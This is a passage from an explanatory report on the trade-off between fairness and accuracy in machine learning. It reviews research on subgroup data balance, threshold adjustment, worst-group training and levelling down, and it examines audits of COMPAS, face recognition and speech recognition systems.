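Rolf and colleagues extended the learning curve to include what a group gains from other people's data:

group error = s × (cases from the group)^(−p) + t × (all cases)^(−q) + d.

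If the groups are alike in everything relevant, s is zero and only the total amount of data matters, as Hardt argued. In the skin data, images from younger patients barely improved predictions for older ones, but images from older patients helped the younger group. The fitted value of p for older patients was about 0.2, so halving their error would take 32 times as many of their images, compared with four times as many if p were 0.5. However, the fitted values were uncertain, and quite different values could match the same results.

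The formula also shows that sampling groups in proportion to their size is generally not the best way to maximise overall accuracy. If s and p are the same for every group, the best share for each group is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). For a minority that makes up 10% of the population, with p = 0.5, this gives

0.1^(2/3) / (0.1^(2/3) + 0.9^(2/3)) = 19%.

Suppose each group follows the earlier learning curve with a 5% floor, and the developer can collect 10,000 cases in total. Raising the minority's share from 10% to 19% cuts its error from 8.2% to 7.3% and raises the majority's by less than 0.1 points. Overall error falls slightly, from 6.26% to 6.23%, so even a developer who cares only about overall accuracy should over-represent the minority. But in the real datasets, p often differed between groups, so the exact formula doesn't always apply.

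A small pilot sample can help a developer decide how much data to collect from each group. Rolf and colleagues fitted their curves to 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres and used them to decide how many more of each to collect. This gave a lower error for the worse-served genre than equal or proportional sampling, without raising the overall error. But the recommendations were unstable when the new sample was much larger than the pilot. For 40,000 new reviews, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost zero to 82% across ten trials.

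Extra data can even lower performance. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 skin images, and all 7,401 showed benign lesions. Removing these images raised the AUC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one.

A developer who can't collect new cases can give more weight to the minority cases already in the data. Rolf and colleagues found that this helped most when a group was nearly absent from the data, but less than a better mix of data would have. Giving existing cases more weight adds no new information about the group. In *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, a performance gap between the sexes persisted after the researchers oversampled female patients.

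### Chest X-rays

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to detect 14 chest diseases, using 112,120 X-rays released by the American National Institutes of Health (NIH). Women's images made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each training set. The training sets were the same size, and the men's and women's images included equal numbers of cases of each disease. The researchers repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data and confirmed the pattern with other networks and a second dataset.

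Models performed worse for whichever sex was missing from the training data. Even when a sex supplied 25% of the images, its average AUC was significantly lower than with a balanced set. But a balanced set served each sex about as well as a set containing only that sex. Replacing half the images in an all-male set with images of women therefore helped women without measurably harming men, so it was not a case of levelling down. Because the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, it can't show how many sick women a hospital would miss.

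Balancing the training data did not make performance equal. Petersen and colleagues point out that even models trained only on women detected some conditions, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), less well in women than in men. Breast tissue might explain this, since its shadow can obscure the lungs. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that breast tissue also makes X-rays harder for human radiologists to read.

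*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation. The researchers kept one image per patient, because some patients had more than a hundred, and again varied the share of women in the training data. In the NIH data, models detected pneumothorax better in men regardless of that share. In CheXpert, another large collection, they detected it better in women. Cropping out the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts, did not close the gaps. Models trained on either collection showed a large gap only when tested on the NIH images.

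A biological cause should have produced similar gaps in both datasets, so Weng and colleagues suspect something specific to each one, such as labelling errors or image quality. A developer with only the NIH data could have balanced it, found that the gap remained, and wrongly concluded that accuracy for women could not be improved. In a summary of the work on equal performance, Petersen (2023) therefore advises developers to rule out errors in labelling and patient selection before they look for the cause of a gap.

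Data from one group can also improve predictions for another. In an earlier study of brain scans, Petersen and colleagues found that raising the share of women in the training data slightly improved the detection of Alzheimer's disease in both women and men. This may be because the disease produces the same pattern in both sexes but women's scans show it more clearly.

### When balance matters

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict when a group's share of the training data affects a model's results for that group. They trained each model on a random sample of the data, then trained it further on sets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The table shows the estimated effect on a group of raising its share from 0% to 100%, averaged over the two groups in each comparison. Balanced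 accuracy is the average of the accuracy among cases with the outcome and the accuracy among cases without it.

| Task | Groups compared | Change in balanced accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, from chest X-rays | Front or side view | +3.4 |
| | Women or men | +0.4 |
| | White or non-white patients | −0.3 |
| | Random halves | 0.0 |
| Malignant skin lesions | Source of the image | +12.9 |
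| | Women or men | +5.8 |
| | Random halves | −1.0 |
| Toxic online comments | Mentions sexual orientation or not | +9.4 |
| | Mentions race or not | +3.7 |
| | Random halves | +0.8 |

The true effect for random halves should be zero, so differences of a point or less mean little. How the hospital took the X-ray mattered more than the patient's sex or race. This seems to conflict with Larrazabal's results, but the tasks and data differed. Alloula's models had also already trained on a mixed sample, so a model could have learned from a group even when that group's share was 0%.

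Groups differed in how much they gained from a larger share of the data, and three common explanations did not consistently account for these differences. The explanations were the group's rarity in the original sample, the model's poor performance on it, and its uneven base rate. The last two closely tracked the gains in the comment data but not in the skin data.

Alloula and colleagues instead examined the internal workings of the models. A neural network turns each image or text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer uses those numbers to make the prediction. If two groups have nearly the same range of representations among cases with the same outcome, the last layer learns much the same thing from either group. If the representations are far apart, what it learns from one group may not apply to the other.

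In a simple test, a model had to classify images of red and green digits as odd or even. Colour is irrelevant to the task, and changing the share of red digits had little effect on accuracy. Leaving the digits below 5 out of the training data sharply reduced accuracy on them, because knowing that 7 is odd doesn't help a model to recognise a 3.

The distance between groups, ε, is the largest difference between the shares of their representations that fall in any one region. It runs from 0, for identical groups, to 1, for groups that don't overlap. Alloula and colleagues prove that if two models use the same representations but learned from different mixes,

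change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by one point, the group's accuracy can change by at most five points. For ordinary accuracy, the theorem holds only if the groups have equal base rates, which it doesn't state. Without that condition, a model that flags everyone and a model that flags nobody could both be 50% accurate in a population with a base rate of 50%, but 80% and 20% accurate in a group with a base rate of 80%, even with ε = 0. The bound does hold for balanced accuracy, the measure in the table. It is only an upper limit, so a large distance doesn't guarantee a large effect.

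In the experiments, when groups were further apart, their accuracy tended to be more sensitive to their share of the data. A further test gives weaker evidence that the distance causes this sensitivity. Training a model to bring the groups closer together reduced the distance by about 13%, and the effect of a group's share on its accuracy fell from one percentage point to about zero.

A developer could therefore measure the distance between groups before paying for more data. But a small distance between white and non-white patients doesn't show that every ethnic group within those categories is well served. Estimates of the distance are also unreliable for groups with few cases.

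### Choosing which data to add

Even where the mix matters, equal shares may not be the best target. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 343 different mixes of each of four datasets. One dataset had pictures of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land, which gave four groups. A model can learn to rely on the background if most waterbirds in the training data appear against water. Many unequal mixes performed about as well as equal shares, and some did better.

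Pan and colleagues also derived a formula for which groups to add next. It treats a model's learned features as bell curves and estimates how easily the model can tell the birds apart and the backgrounds apart. It then uses these estimates to calculate which small change in the mix would most increase the average of the four groups' accuracies. The best change sometimes makes the groups' shares less equal.

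They tested the formula from three starting mixes, adding the same number of cases each time. Accuracy rose faster with the formula than when they moved straight towards equal shares. They chose these mixes because the theory predicted a large advantage for them, so a typical developer may gain less.

Researchers can also use the formula to decide how often to repeat existing cases. In one bird dataset, repeating images until the groups were equal gave an average group accuracy of 76.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%. Repeating them to match the formula's mix raised these figures to 82.1% and 54.1%. The paper reports an average of 77.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 83.7% for discarding images until the groups were equal. At least one of those two figures must be wrong, because the worst group's accuracy can't be higher than the average.

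## Experiments on the accuracy cost of fairness methods

Collecting better data can help a badly served group without hurting anyone else, but it takes time and money. Developers often try something cheaper, such as changing how the model learns or how an institution turns scores into decisions. If these methods always made predictions less accurate, accuracy could not stand in for fairness, because the most accurate system would never be the fairest. If they never reduced accuracy, the choice between accuracy and fairness would matter less. Researchers have found accuracy losses from zero to about 16 percentage points, and much of the variation comes from which fairness criterion they imposed and which kind of accuracy they measured.

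### Adjusting thresholds

The method that Hardt and colleagues proposed for equalized odds leaves the model alone and changes only the thresholds. A lender needs the scores, groups and outcomes of past borrowers, and then works as follows:

1. For each group, calculate the false positive rate and the true positive rate (the share of people with the outcome whom the system flags) at every possible threshold.
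2. Add the pairs of rates that the lender could reach by choosing at random between two thresholds.
3. Keep only the pairs that every group can reach.
4. From these, pick the pair with the lowest cost, given how bad each kind of mistake is.
5. Give each group the threshold, or the random mix of thresholds, that produces this pair.

The second step is necessary because, without random choices, the only pairs the groups share may be those for refusing everyone and refusing no one.

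Suppose two groups each contain 100 people who defaulted and 100 who repaid, with these scores:

| Group | Risk score | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 60 | 0 |
| A | 0.75 | 30 | 10 |
| A | 0.25 | 10 | 30 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 0.8 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 0.2 | 20 | 80 |

With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, both error rates are 10% in group A and 20% in group B, so accuracy is 90% and 80%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the lender can do no better for group B. To equalize the rates, it tosses a coin for each applicant in group A to choose between thresholds of 0.9 and 0.1. Applicants with a score of 1 are always refused, those with a score of 0 always get a loan, and the coin decides the rest. The lender now refuses 60 + 20 = 80 of the 100 defaulters in group A and 20 of the 100 people who repaid. Both groups have error rates of 20%, but this is levelling down,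 because accuracy for group A has fallen to 80% and nobody in group B is better off.

Approximate equality reduces accuracy less. If the lender accepts a gap of five percentage points in each rate, it needs to use the coin for only half of group A's applicants, and their accuracy falls only to 85%.

A weaker criterion, which Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity, reduces accuracy less. For a lender, it means approving the same share of borrowers who would repay in every group. Here the lender could meet it by keeping the 0.5 threshold but also refusing a third of group A's applicants with a score of 0.25. Accuracy for group A would then be about 87%.

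Hardt and colleagues estimated the costs of fairness methods using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing four racial groups. Their hypothetical lender profits from borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. It earns the most when it sets a separate credit-score threshold for each race based only on profit.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
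| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white borrowers, and the lender had to classify every group as poorly as the one whose defaults were hardest to predict. These losses are in profit, and the estimates for Broward County measured additional crime under similar constraints, so neither measures lost accuracy.

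### More elaborate methods

Many researchers assumed that such a simple adjustment must waste accuracy, and proposed methods that alter the training data or build the fairness constraint into training. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared these methods using about 11,000 models. The main experiments used five tasks from an American census survey, such as predicting income or health insurance, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each. For each task, they trained 1,000 models using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, and compared error rates across four racial groups.

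Earlier comparisons were often uneven. Some compared a new method that met equalized odds only approximately with a threshold adjustment that met it exactly. Others used underlying models of different quality for the two methods. Cruz and Hardt allowed every method the same deviation from equalized odds. They also reset each constrained model's thresholds purely for accuracy, a step they call unprocessing, to see how good its scores were without the constraint.

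They then picked the most accurate model for each task and adjusted only its thresholds. At every level of tolerance, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within statistical error. On three of the five tasks, the most accurate model came from a fairness method. That method had apparently found better scores, possibly because fairness methods can use much more computing power.

A theorem from the original paper on equalized odds helps to explain the result. For losses between 0 and 1, adjusting the thresholds of an imperfect score gives an average loss that exceeds the lowest possible under equalized odds by at most

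2√2 × d,

where d measures how far the score is from the ideal one. It is the largest difference between the two scores in the share of people above any threshold, among people with the same group and outcome. If d is 0.01, the extra loss is at most 0.028. Standard methods probably come close to the ideal score on tables of data like these. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text.

A developer who wants equalized odds on such data should therefore start with the most accurate model available. But on the income task, the most accurate model's error rates still differed by up to 38 percentage points among the four racial groups, and reducing that gap lowered accuracy somewhat.

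### Programmes with limited places

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) found much smaller losses of accuracy in four settings where an organisation can't help everyone. Johnson County in Kansas wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of going to jail. San José had too few inspectors to check 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties every year. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out. The fourth setting was a hypothetical programme that used public data to find 1,000 classroom fundraising requests that were likely to fail.

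The researchers set a separate threshold for each group so that the programme would reach the same share of people in need in each, which equalizes false negative rates. They kept the total number of places fixed. They chose the thresholds on one period's data and tested them on a later period. Before the adjustment, the Johnson County model reached a 50% larger share of white people in need than of non-white people in need, and in El Salvador the disparity between students of normal age and older students was as high as 250%. The adjustment greatly reduced the disparities. In all four settings, the positive predictive value of the list changed by no more than one percentage point.

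A likely reason is that many people near the threshold have almost the same risk. If a programme with 500 places replaces 50 people with others whose risk is five percentage points lower, it reaches 2.5 fewer people in need on average, and its positive predictive value falls by half a percentage point. Overall accuracy would fall even less. Each person in need who loses a place to someone not in need adds two mistakes, so among 20,000 people those replacements would lower accuracy by 0.025 percentage points.

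If the programme reaches about as many people in need after the adjustment as before, each additional person it reaches in one group means one fewer in the other. This differs from levelling down because the worse-served group gains what the better-served group loses. Rodolfa and colleagues also equalized only one error rate, which generally reduces accuracy less than equalizing two.

### Property taxes

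Accuracy and fairness can also improve together. American counties tax homes on their estimated value, and estimates based on little information tend towards the local average. Suppose an assessor values a $100,000 house at $150,000 and a $300,000 house at $250,000. At a 1% tax rate, the first owner pays 1.5% of the house's real value and the second pays 0.83%. Better information would bring both estimates closer to the real values and make the tax fairer to the owner of the cheaper house.

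In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied the relationship between accuracy and fairness in property tax assessment, using 26 million home sales. They measured accuracy by the average percentage error and fairness by how far owners of cheap homes were overtaxed compared with owners of expensive ones. In 2,059 counties, they compared a model that used three facts about each property with one that used up to 12 more. The extra facts significantly changed both accuracy and fairness in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. They also added census data about neighbourhoods to models based on existing assessments in 1,619 counties. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of these counties, and both improved in 229 of the 238.

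Their analysis also explains when the two can conflict. If assessments and prices are on a log scale and the average assessment stays the same, the gain in fairness is proportional to

increase in the variance of assessments + fall in their mean squared error.

A model can become more accurate but less fair if it makes assessments more alike. Appeals can have the same effect because they mostly correct overestimates of expensive homes. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth.

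The study is good evidence that improving a crude model can help the people it serves worst. But it provides little evidence about how much a fairness constraint would reduce accuracy, since the researchers imposed none and only added information. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that conflicts between accuracy and fairness may be more common where assessors are already close to the best attainable accuracy. The study's main measure of fairness also compares cheap and expensive homes, not social groups, although adding census data tended to lower assessments in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black.

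### Different baselines and small groups

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports the largest losses of accuracy. Narla applied a widely used program for threshold adjustment in eight evaluations, five of which report how much accuracy the models lost under demographic parity. In data on law students, the gap between racial groups in the share predicted to pass the bar exam fell from about 34 percentage points to about 1 for all three models. One model lost 15.9 points of accuracy, another 14.8, and the third 1.0. In survey data on medical care, the losses were between 7.1 and 13.3 points. They were at most 3.5 points for COMPAS and for census income data, and one COMPAS model became slightly more accurate.

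These figures probably overstate the accuracy lost to fairness constraints in some cases, because Narla also changed how the thresholds were chosen. The original models used an ordinary threshold, but the program set new ones to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without the outcome. This change can lower ordinary accuracy even without a fairness constraint. Suppose 90% of students pass an exam. Predicting that everyone will pass is 90% accurate but has a balanced accuracy of only 50%. A rule that is right about 80% of those who pass and 80% of those who fail has a balanced accuracy of 80%, but its ordinary accuracy is also 80%, 10 points lower than predicting that everyone will pass. Narla did not run the comparison that would separate the two effects.

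Reporting only the gap between groups can hide a rise in predicted defaults across all of them. Before the adjustment, one model for an online lender predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Afterwards the ratio was close to 1, but only because predicted defaults had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every quarter, twice the actual default rate. If the lender relied on these predictions, it would refuse loans to many borrowers who would have repaid them. For this lender Narla reported the AUC instead of accuracy, and the AUC is unaffected by a change of threshold.

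Very small groups can also distort the results. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. One model's error rates appeared to differ by 100 percentage points between racial groups, but by only 29.6 points when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people. Excluding these groups makes the figure more reliable but removes the smallest minorities from the audit.

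Choosing thresholds on the training data caused a further problem with random forests, which can fit that data almost perfectly. In data on school students, this increased the gap in positive predictions between girls and boys from 23.5 to 36.3 points. When Narla chose the thresholds on data that the model had not seen, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

### Training for the worst-served group

Large neural networks can also memorise their training data, which creates a similar difficulty for methods that change the training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all cases. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or worst-group training, instead minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed an efficient way to do this:

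1. Start with a weight for each group.
2. Take a training case and measure the model's loss on it.
3. Raise the weight of that case's group, more steeply if the loss is high, and rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
4. Change the model to reduce its loss on the case, with a larger change if the group's weight is high.
5. Repeat with further cases.

For example, if two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.6, multiplying the weights by e^0.2 and e^0.6 and then rescaling gives about 40% and 60%, so the model learns more from the second group. Developers need to know each person's group only during training, whereas threshold adjustment requires it when they use the model.

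The method at first gave little or no benefit on two of three tasks. The networks had memorised nearly every training case, so even the worst group's training loss was close to zero, leaving almost nothing to minimise. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent this, either by penalising large weights in the network or by stopping training early. They then compared the two kinds of training, tuning each in a similar way.

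| Task | Average accuracy, ordinary → worst-group training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary → worst-group training |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds or landbirds | 97.0% → 93.5% | 63.7% → 91.4% |
| Blond or dark hair | 94.9% → 92.9% | 47.8% → 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 82.8% → 81.4% | 66.4% → 77.7% |

Average accuracy fell in every task, so some better-served groups must have lost accuracy. But the worst-served groups gained between 11 and 41 percentage points, so this was not levelling down. Simply giving rare groups more weight worked almost as well on the two image tasks, but it lowered the worst group's accuracy on the sentence task to 64.8%.

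The groups here combine a characteristic with the correct answer. In the hair task, for example, blond men are one group and dark-haired men another, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. Accuracy for blond men is the share whom the system recognises as blond, so subtracting it from 1 gives the false negative rate for men. Worst-group training with groups like these can therefore reduce an error rate that the accuracy for all men would not show.

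### Levelling down in image classifiers

Many other fairness methods did much worse in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained networks to recognise features such as eyeglasses in photographs of celebrities and compared the results for men and women. The existing methods they tested narrowed the gap in true positive rates but lowered accuracy for both groups, whereas ordinary levelling down lowers it only for the better-served group.

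Their explanation divides error into noise, bias and variance. A large network fits its training images almost perfectly, so noise and bias are close to zero on them, and the network makes almost no errors on either group. A constraint that compares errors on those images is therefore already satisfied and gives the network no information about the gap on new images, which comes from variance. A method can still narrow that gap by making predictions less accurate, since even random predictions satisfy equalized odds.

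Zietlow and colleagues therefore tried to reduce the variance by creating more varied training images. They used a generative model to blend photographs that shared the feature the network was learning. When they added these images to 10,000 originals for whichever sex the network served worse, accuracy for that sex rose from 85.7% to 85.9%, and overall accuracy also rose slightly. But the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. A developer who looked only at that gap would have rejected the change, even though it made the system very slightly more accurate for the worse-served group.

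The trade-off returned when four groups were defined by sex and correct answer, as in worst-group training. With 160,000 images, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

Philosophers and legal scholars have long objected that levelling down harms some people and benefits nobody. Zietlow and colleagues conclude that, where accuracy is the concern, developers should judge a system by how well it serves the worst-served group. Worst-group training follows the same principle, and its results show that only some methods of helping a badly served group cause levelling down.

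Hardt and colleagues argue that equalized odds makes inaccurate predictions reduce the lender's profits, and the lender can invest in better ones. Otherwise, the harm falls on the badly predicted group, which can do nothing about it. This is a good reason to impose the criterion on lenders who could improve their data. But until they do, creditworthy borrowers in the better-predicted group are denied loans they would otherwise get, and the incentive achieves nothing if the outcome is too noisy to predict better.

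### Cofone's argument

In a draft paper, *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone (2025) rejects the idea of a general trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Cofone points out that researchers measure accuracy against the recorded outcome, not the real one. An employer wants good workers, but an algorithm may predict who resembles past hires. Arrest records are biased because police arrest Black suspects more readily, so a fairness method that predicts arrests less accurately might predict crime more accurately.

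Cofone concludes that a trade-off can exist only if three conditions hold:

1. The fairness criterion doesn't itself involve accuracy.
2. The recorded outcome closely tracks the real one.
3. The recorded outcome is not biased.

The first condition is mistaken because a criterion can require error rates to be equal without requiring them to be low. Cofone argues that equalized odds can't conflict with accuracy because it compares error rates. But in the example of the two groups of borrowers, equalized odds reduced group A's accuracy from 90% to 80%, even though the scores were calibrated and the outcomes correct. Similarly, the theorem on equal accuracy shows that if predictions must be equally accurate for both groups, neither group's error rate can be lower than the lowest attainable for the harder-to-predict group.

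The other two conditions are more plausible, but they mean only that a measured loss of accuracy may not be real. A fairness method doesn't identify which records are wrong. Equalizing detention rates, for example, would exactly offset the bias in arrest records only if the adjustment happened to be the same size as the bias. Cofone accepts that it could correct too little or too much. Researchers can check this only where they know the true outcome, as in experiments that deliberately add errors to the records.

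Cofone also draws on research into model multiplicity, which has found that developers can usually choose among several models with similar accuracy but different errors. A developer who stops at the first accurate model may therefore miss an equally accurate one that treats a minority better. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern the best attainable predictions. The projects with limited places and the property tax study support Cofone against the claim that fairness always reduces accuracy. They don't show that the trade-off is absent for a lender whose records are sound and whose model is already close to the best attainable.

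## Audits of systems in use

Audits measure how people fare with systems that courts, employers or phone companies already use, whereas experiments show how a minority can fare under conditions that researchers choose. Some auditors run a system on photographs or recordings for which they know the right answers. Others obtain a system's past predictions and compare them with what people later did. Auditors of hiring systems often have only the recommendations, which show whom a system favours but not how often it is right.

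### Sampling error in small groups

An auditor can rarely check every prediction, so audits estimate a group's error from a sample. By luck, the sample may contain more or fewer mistakes than usual. If the true error is e and the sample has n people, about 95% of samples give an estimate within

1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n)

of the truth. For a true error of 10%, this margin is 0.6 percentage points with 10,000 people and 5.9 points with 100. An audit that samples everyone in proportion therefore measures the majority's error precisely and the minority's poorly.

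Suppose a system's true error rate is 10% for the majority and 15% for the minority. If an audit samples only 100 minority members, the margin of error on their rate is 7 points, so the auditor often can't distinguish the gap from chance. Estimating a 10% error rate to within 2 points takes about 860 people. That number is almost the same whether the group is large or small, so an auditor who wants equally precise results for both groups has to sample the minority at a higher rate.

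False positive rates are harder to measure because they are calculated only from people without the outcome. If 30 of the 100 minority members don't have it, the margin of error around a false positive rate of 10% is nearly 11 points. Even if the system makes no mistakes about those 30, its actual false positive rate could be almost 10%. When an audit reports "no significant difference" for a small group, the sample may just have been too small to detect one.

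Checking many groups increases the chance of finding a gap that isn't real. If an auditor compares 20 groups with the majority at the 5% significance level and none really differs, on average about one will appear to differ by chance. Auditors usually correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison, which makes real gaps in small groups even harder to confirm.

### The COMPAS dispute

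The best-known audit of a risk score is *Machine Bias*, an investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) for the news organisation ProPublica. They obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, so sampling error was a minor issue. They then checked who faced new charges within two years, which is an imperfect measure of who committed crimes. COMPAS was wrong about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but the kinds of mistake differed.

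A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, gives the counts. The reporters treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |
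| Share of people with low scores who reoffended | 35.0% | 28.8% |

The gap in accuracy between Black and white defendants is 3.2 points, with a margin of error of 2.4, so it is probably real but small. The gap in false positive rates is 21 points, with a margin of error of about 3. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. White defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black defendants who did to have a low score.

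Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, disputed the analysis in a report that July. Its researchers Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan wrote that the scores separated reoffenders from others about equally well in both groups. They also argued that a judge doesn't know who will reoffend and needs to know how far to trust a score. By that standard COMPAS treated the groups similarly, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended. Chouldechova's analysis of the same data also found that the scores were well calibrated within each group.

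Both sides had calculated their figures correctly but disagreed about which figures should be equal. The impossibility proofs that followed showed why COMPAS could not satisfy everyone. Chouldechova's identity also gives a rough idea of how much the base rates contributed to the gap in false positive rates. Across all defendants, the positive predictive value was 61% and the false negative rate was 37%. If both groups had had those figures, the false positive rates would have been 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, a gap of 16 points instead of 21.

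A more accurate score would have made the gap smaller, so this doesn't excuse it. COMPAS was correct for about 65% of defendants, while predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for about 55%. The reporters found it even less reliable for violent crime, since only 20% of the people it predicted would commit violent crimes did so.

Angwin and colleagues also tested whether defendants' histories explained the disparity. After they accounted for criminal record, later offending, age and gender, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to receive a higher score for future crime of any kind. This doesn't prove that the score used race, because COMPAS also considers circumstances such as employment and family background, and a difference in any of them could produce such a gap. As the examples with a single threshold showed, even correct estimates can produce different scores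 among people with the same eventual outcome.

COMPAS became the standard example of a system with nearly equal accuracy for Black and white defendants but unequal errors. It is hard to accept that equal accuracy is enough to make such a system fair, because that would mean Black defendants who would not have reoffended had no grounds to complain about scores that courts use to decide who goes free before trial.

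### Face analysis

Other audits found large differences in accuracy itself. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, which included far more dark-skinned faces than the usual test collections.

The systems were 88% to 94% accurate overall. IBM's system misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's had the highest overall accuracy but still misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women. The photographs included about 270 darker-skinned women, so the margin of error for IBM's figure is nearly 6 points, far too small to explain the gap between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

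The results are also relevant to the claim that the best attainable accuracy is enough for fairness. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after the three companies had released new versions, and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The original error rates were therefore well above what the companies could achieve. Because the second test used the same photographs, some of the improvement may not have carried over to other faces.

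In a 2019 report for NIST, the American standards institute, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. An algorithm makes a false match when it treats photographs of two people as showing the same person. False match rates often differed across demographic groups by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. Misses, in which an algorithm fails to match two photographs of the same person, varied much less. Many algorithms made the most false matches among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, but some algorithms developed in China made few among East Asians.

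Accuracy is a particularly poor guide to fairness in face recognition because most pairs of faces don't match. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people in one group and 1 in 100 in another. Its accuracy on those pairs is 99.99% for the first group and 99% for the second, a difference of less than one percentage point. British police use searches that compare a photograph with a list of people. If the list held 1,000 other people from the same group as the person photographed, this algorithm would produce an average of 0.1 false matches per search for the first group and 10 for the second.

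Alsayed (2026), in *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness*, warns that police who rely on a single accuracy figure can miss differences in error rates between groups. Alsayed's example is a system with 75% accuracy and false positive rates of 20% to 35% across racial groups. The paper doesn't identify the system or its test data, so the example illustrates the problem but provides little evidence about any product.

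### Speech recognition

Companies use speech recognition to transcribe job interviews, schools use it in reading tests, and doctors use it to take notes during visits. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) warns that speech recognition errors can affect hiring, grades and medical records. The standard measure of these errors is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

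In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

Newer speech recognition systems make far fewer mistakes, but the disparity often remains. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading aloud. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with all nine systems. Differences in vocabulary could not explain the results, because all the speakers read from the same set of sentences.

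The size of the gap depends on the measure. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest error rate for Black speakers, 8.5%, but the widest relative gap, because its error rate for white speakers was only 2.8%. Wav2Vec2, an older system, had the smallest ratio between the error rates of its worst-served and best-served groups, yet it got 41.6% of Black speakers' words wrong. A buyer who looked only at the ratio would choose the system that served Black speakers worst. Ginjala and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's error rate along with the relative gap.

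OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 had error rates of 10.3% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers, a difference within the margin of sampling error. But its worst error rate across ethnic groups was 3.1 times its best, so some other group had an error rate of about 3.3%. An audit that compared only Black and white speakers would have missed that gap.

The same study includes a counterexample to the claim that high overall accuracy is enough for fairness. The table shows word error rates for three versions of Whisper on volunteers' recordings, including 511 by speakers with Indian accents.

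| Version | All speakers | Speakers with Indian accents |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 16.6% | 17.6% |
| Medium | 12.6% | 13.2% |
| Large-v3 | 11.0% | 19.0% |

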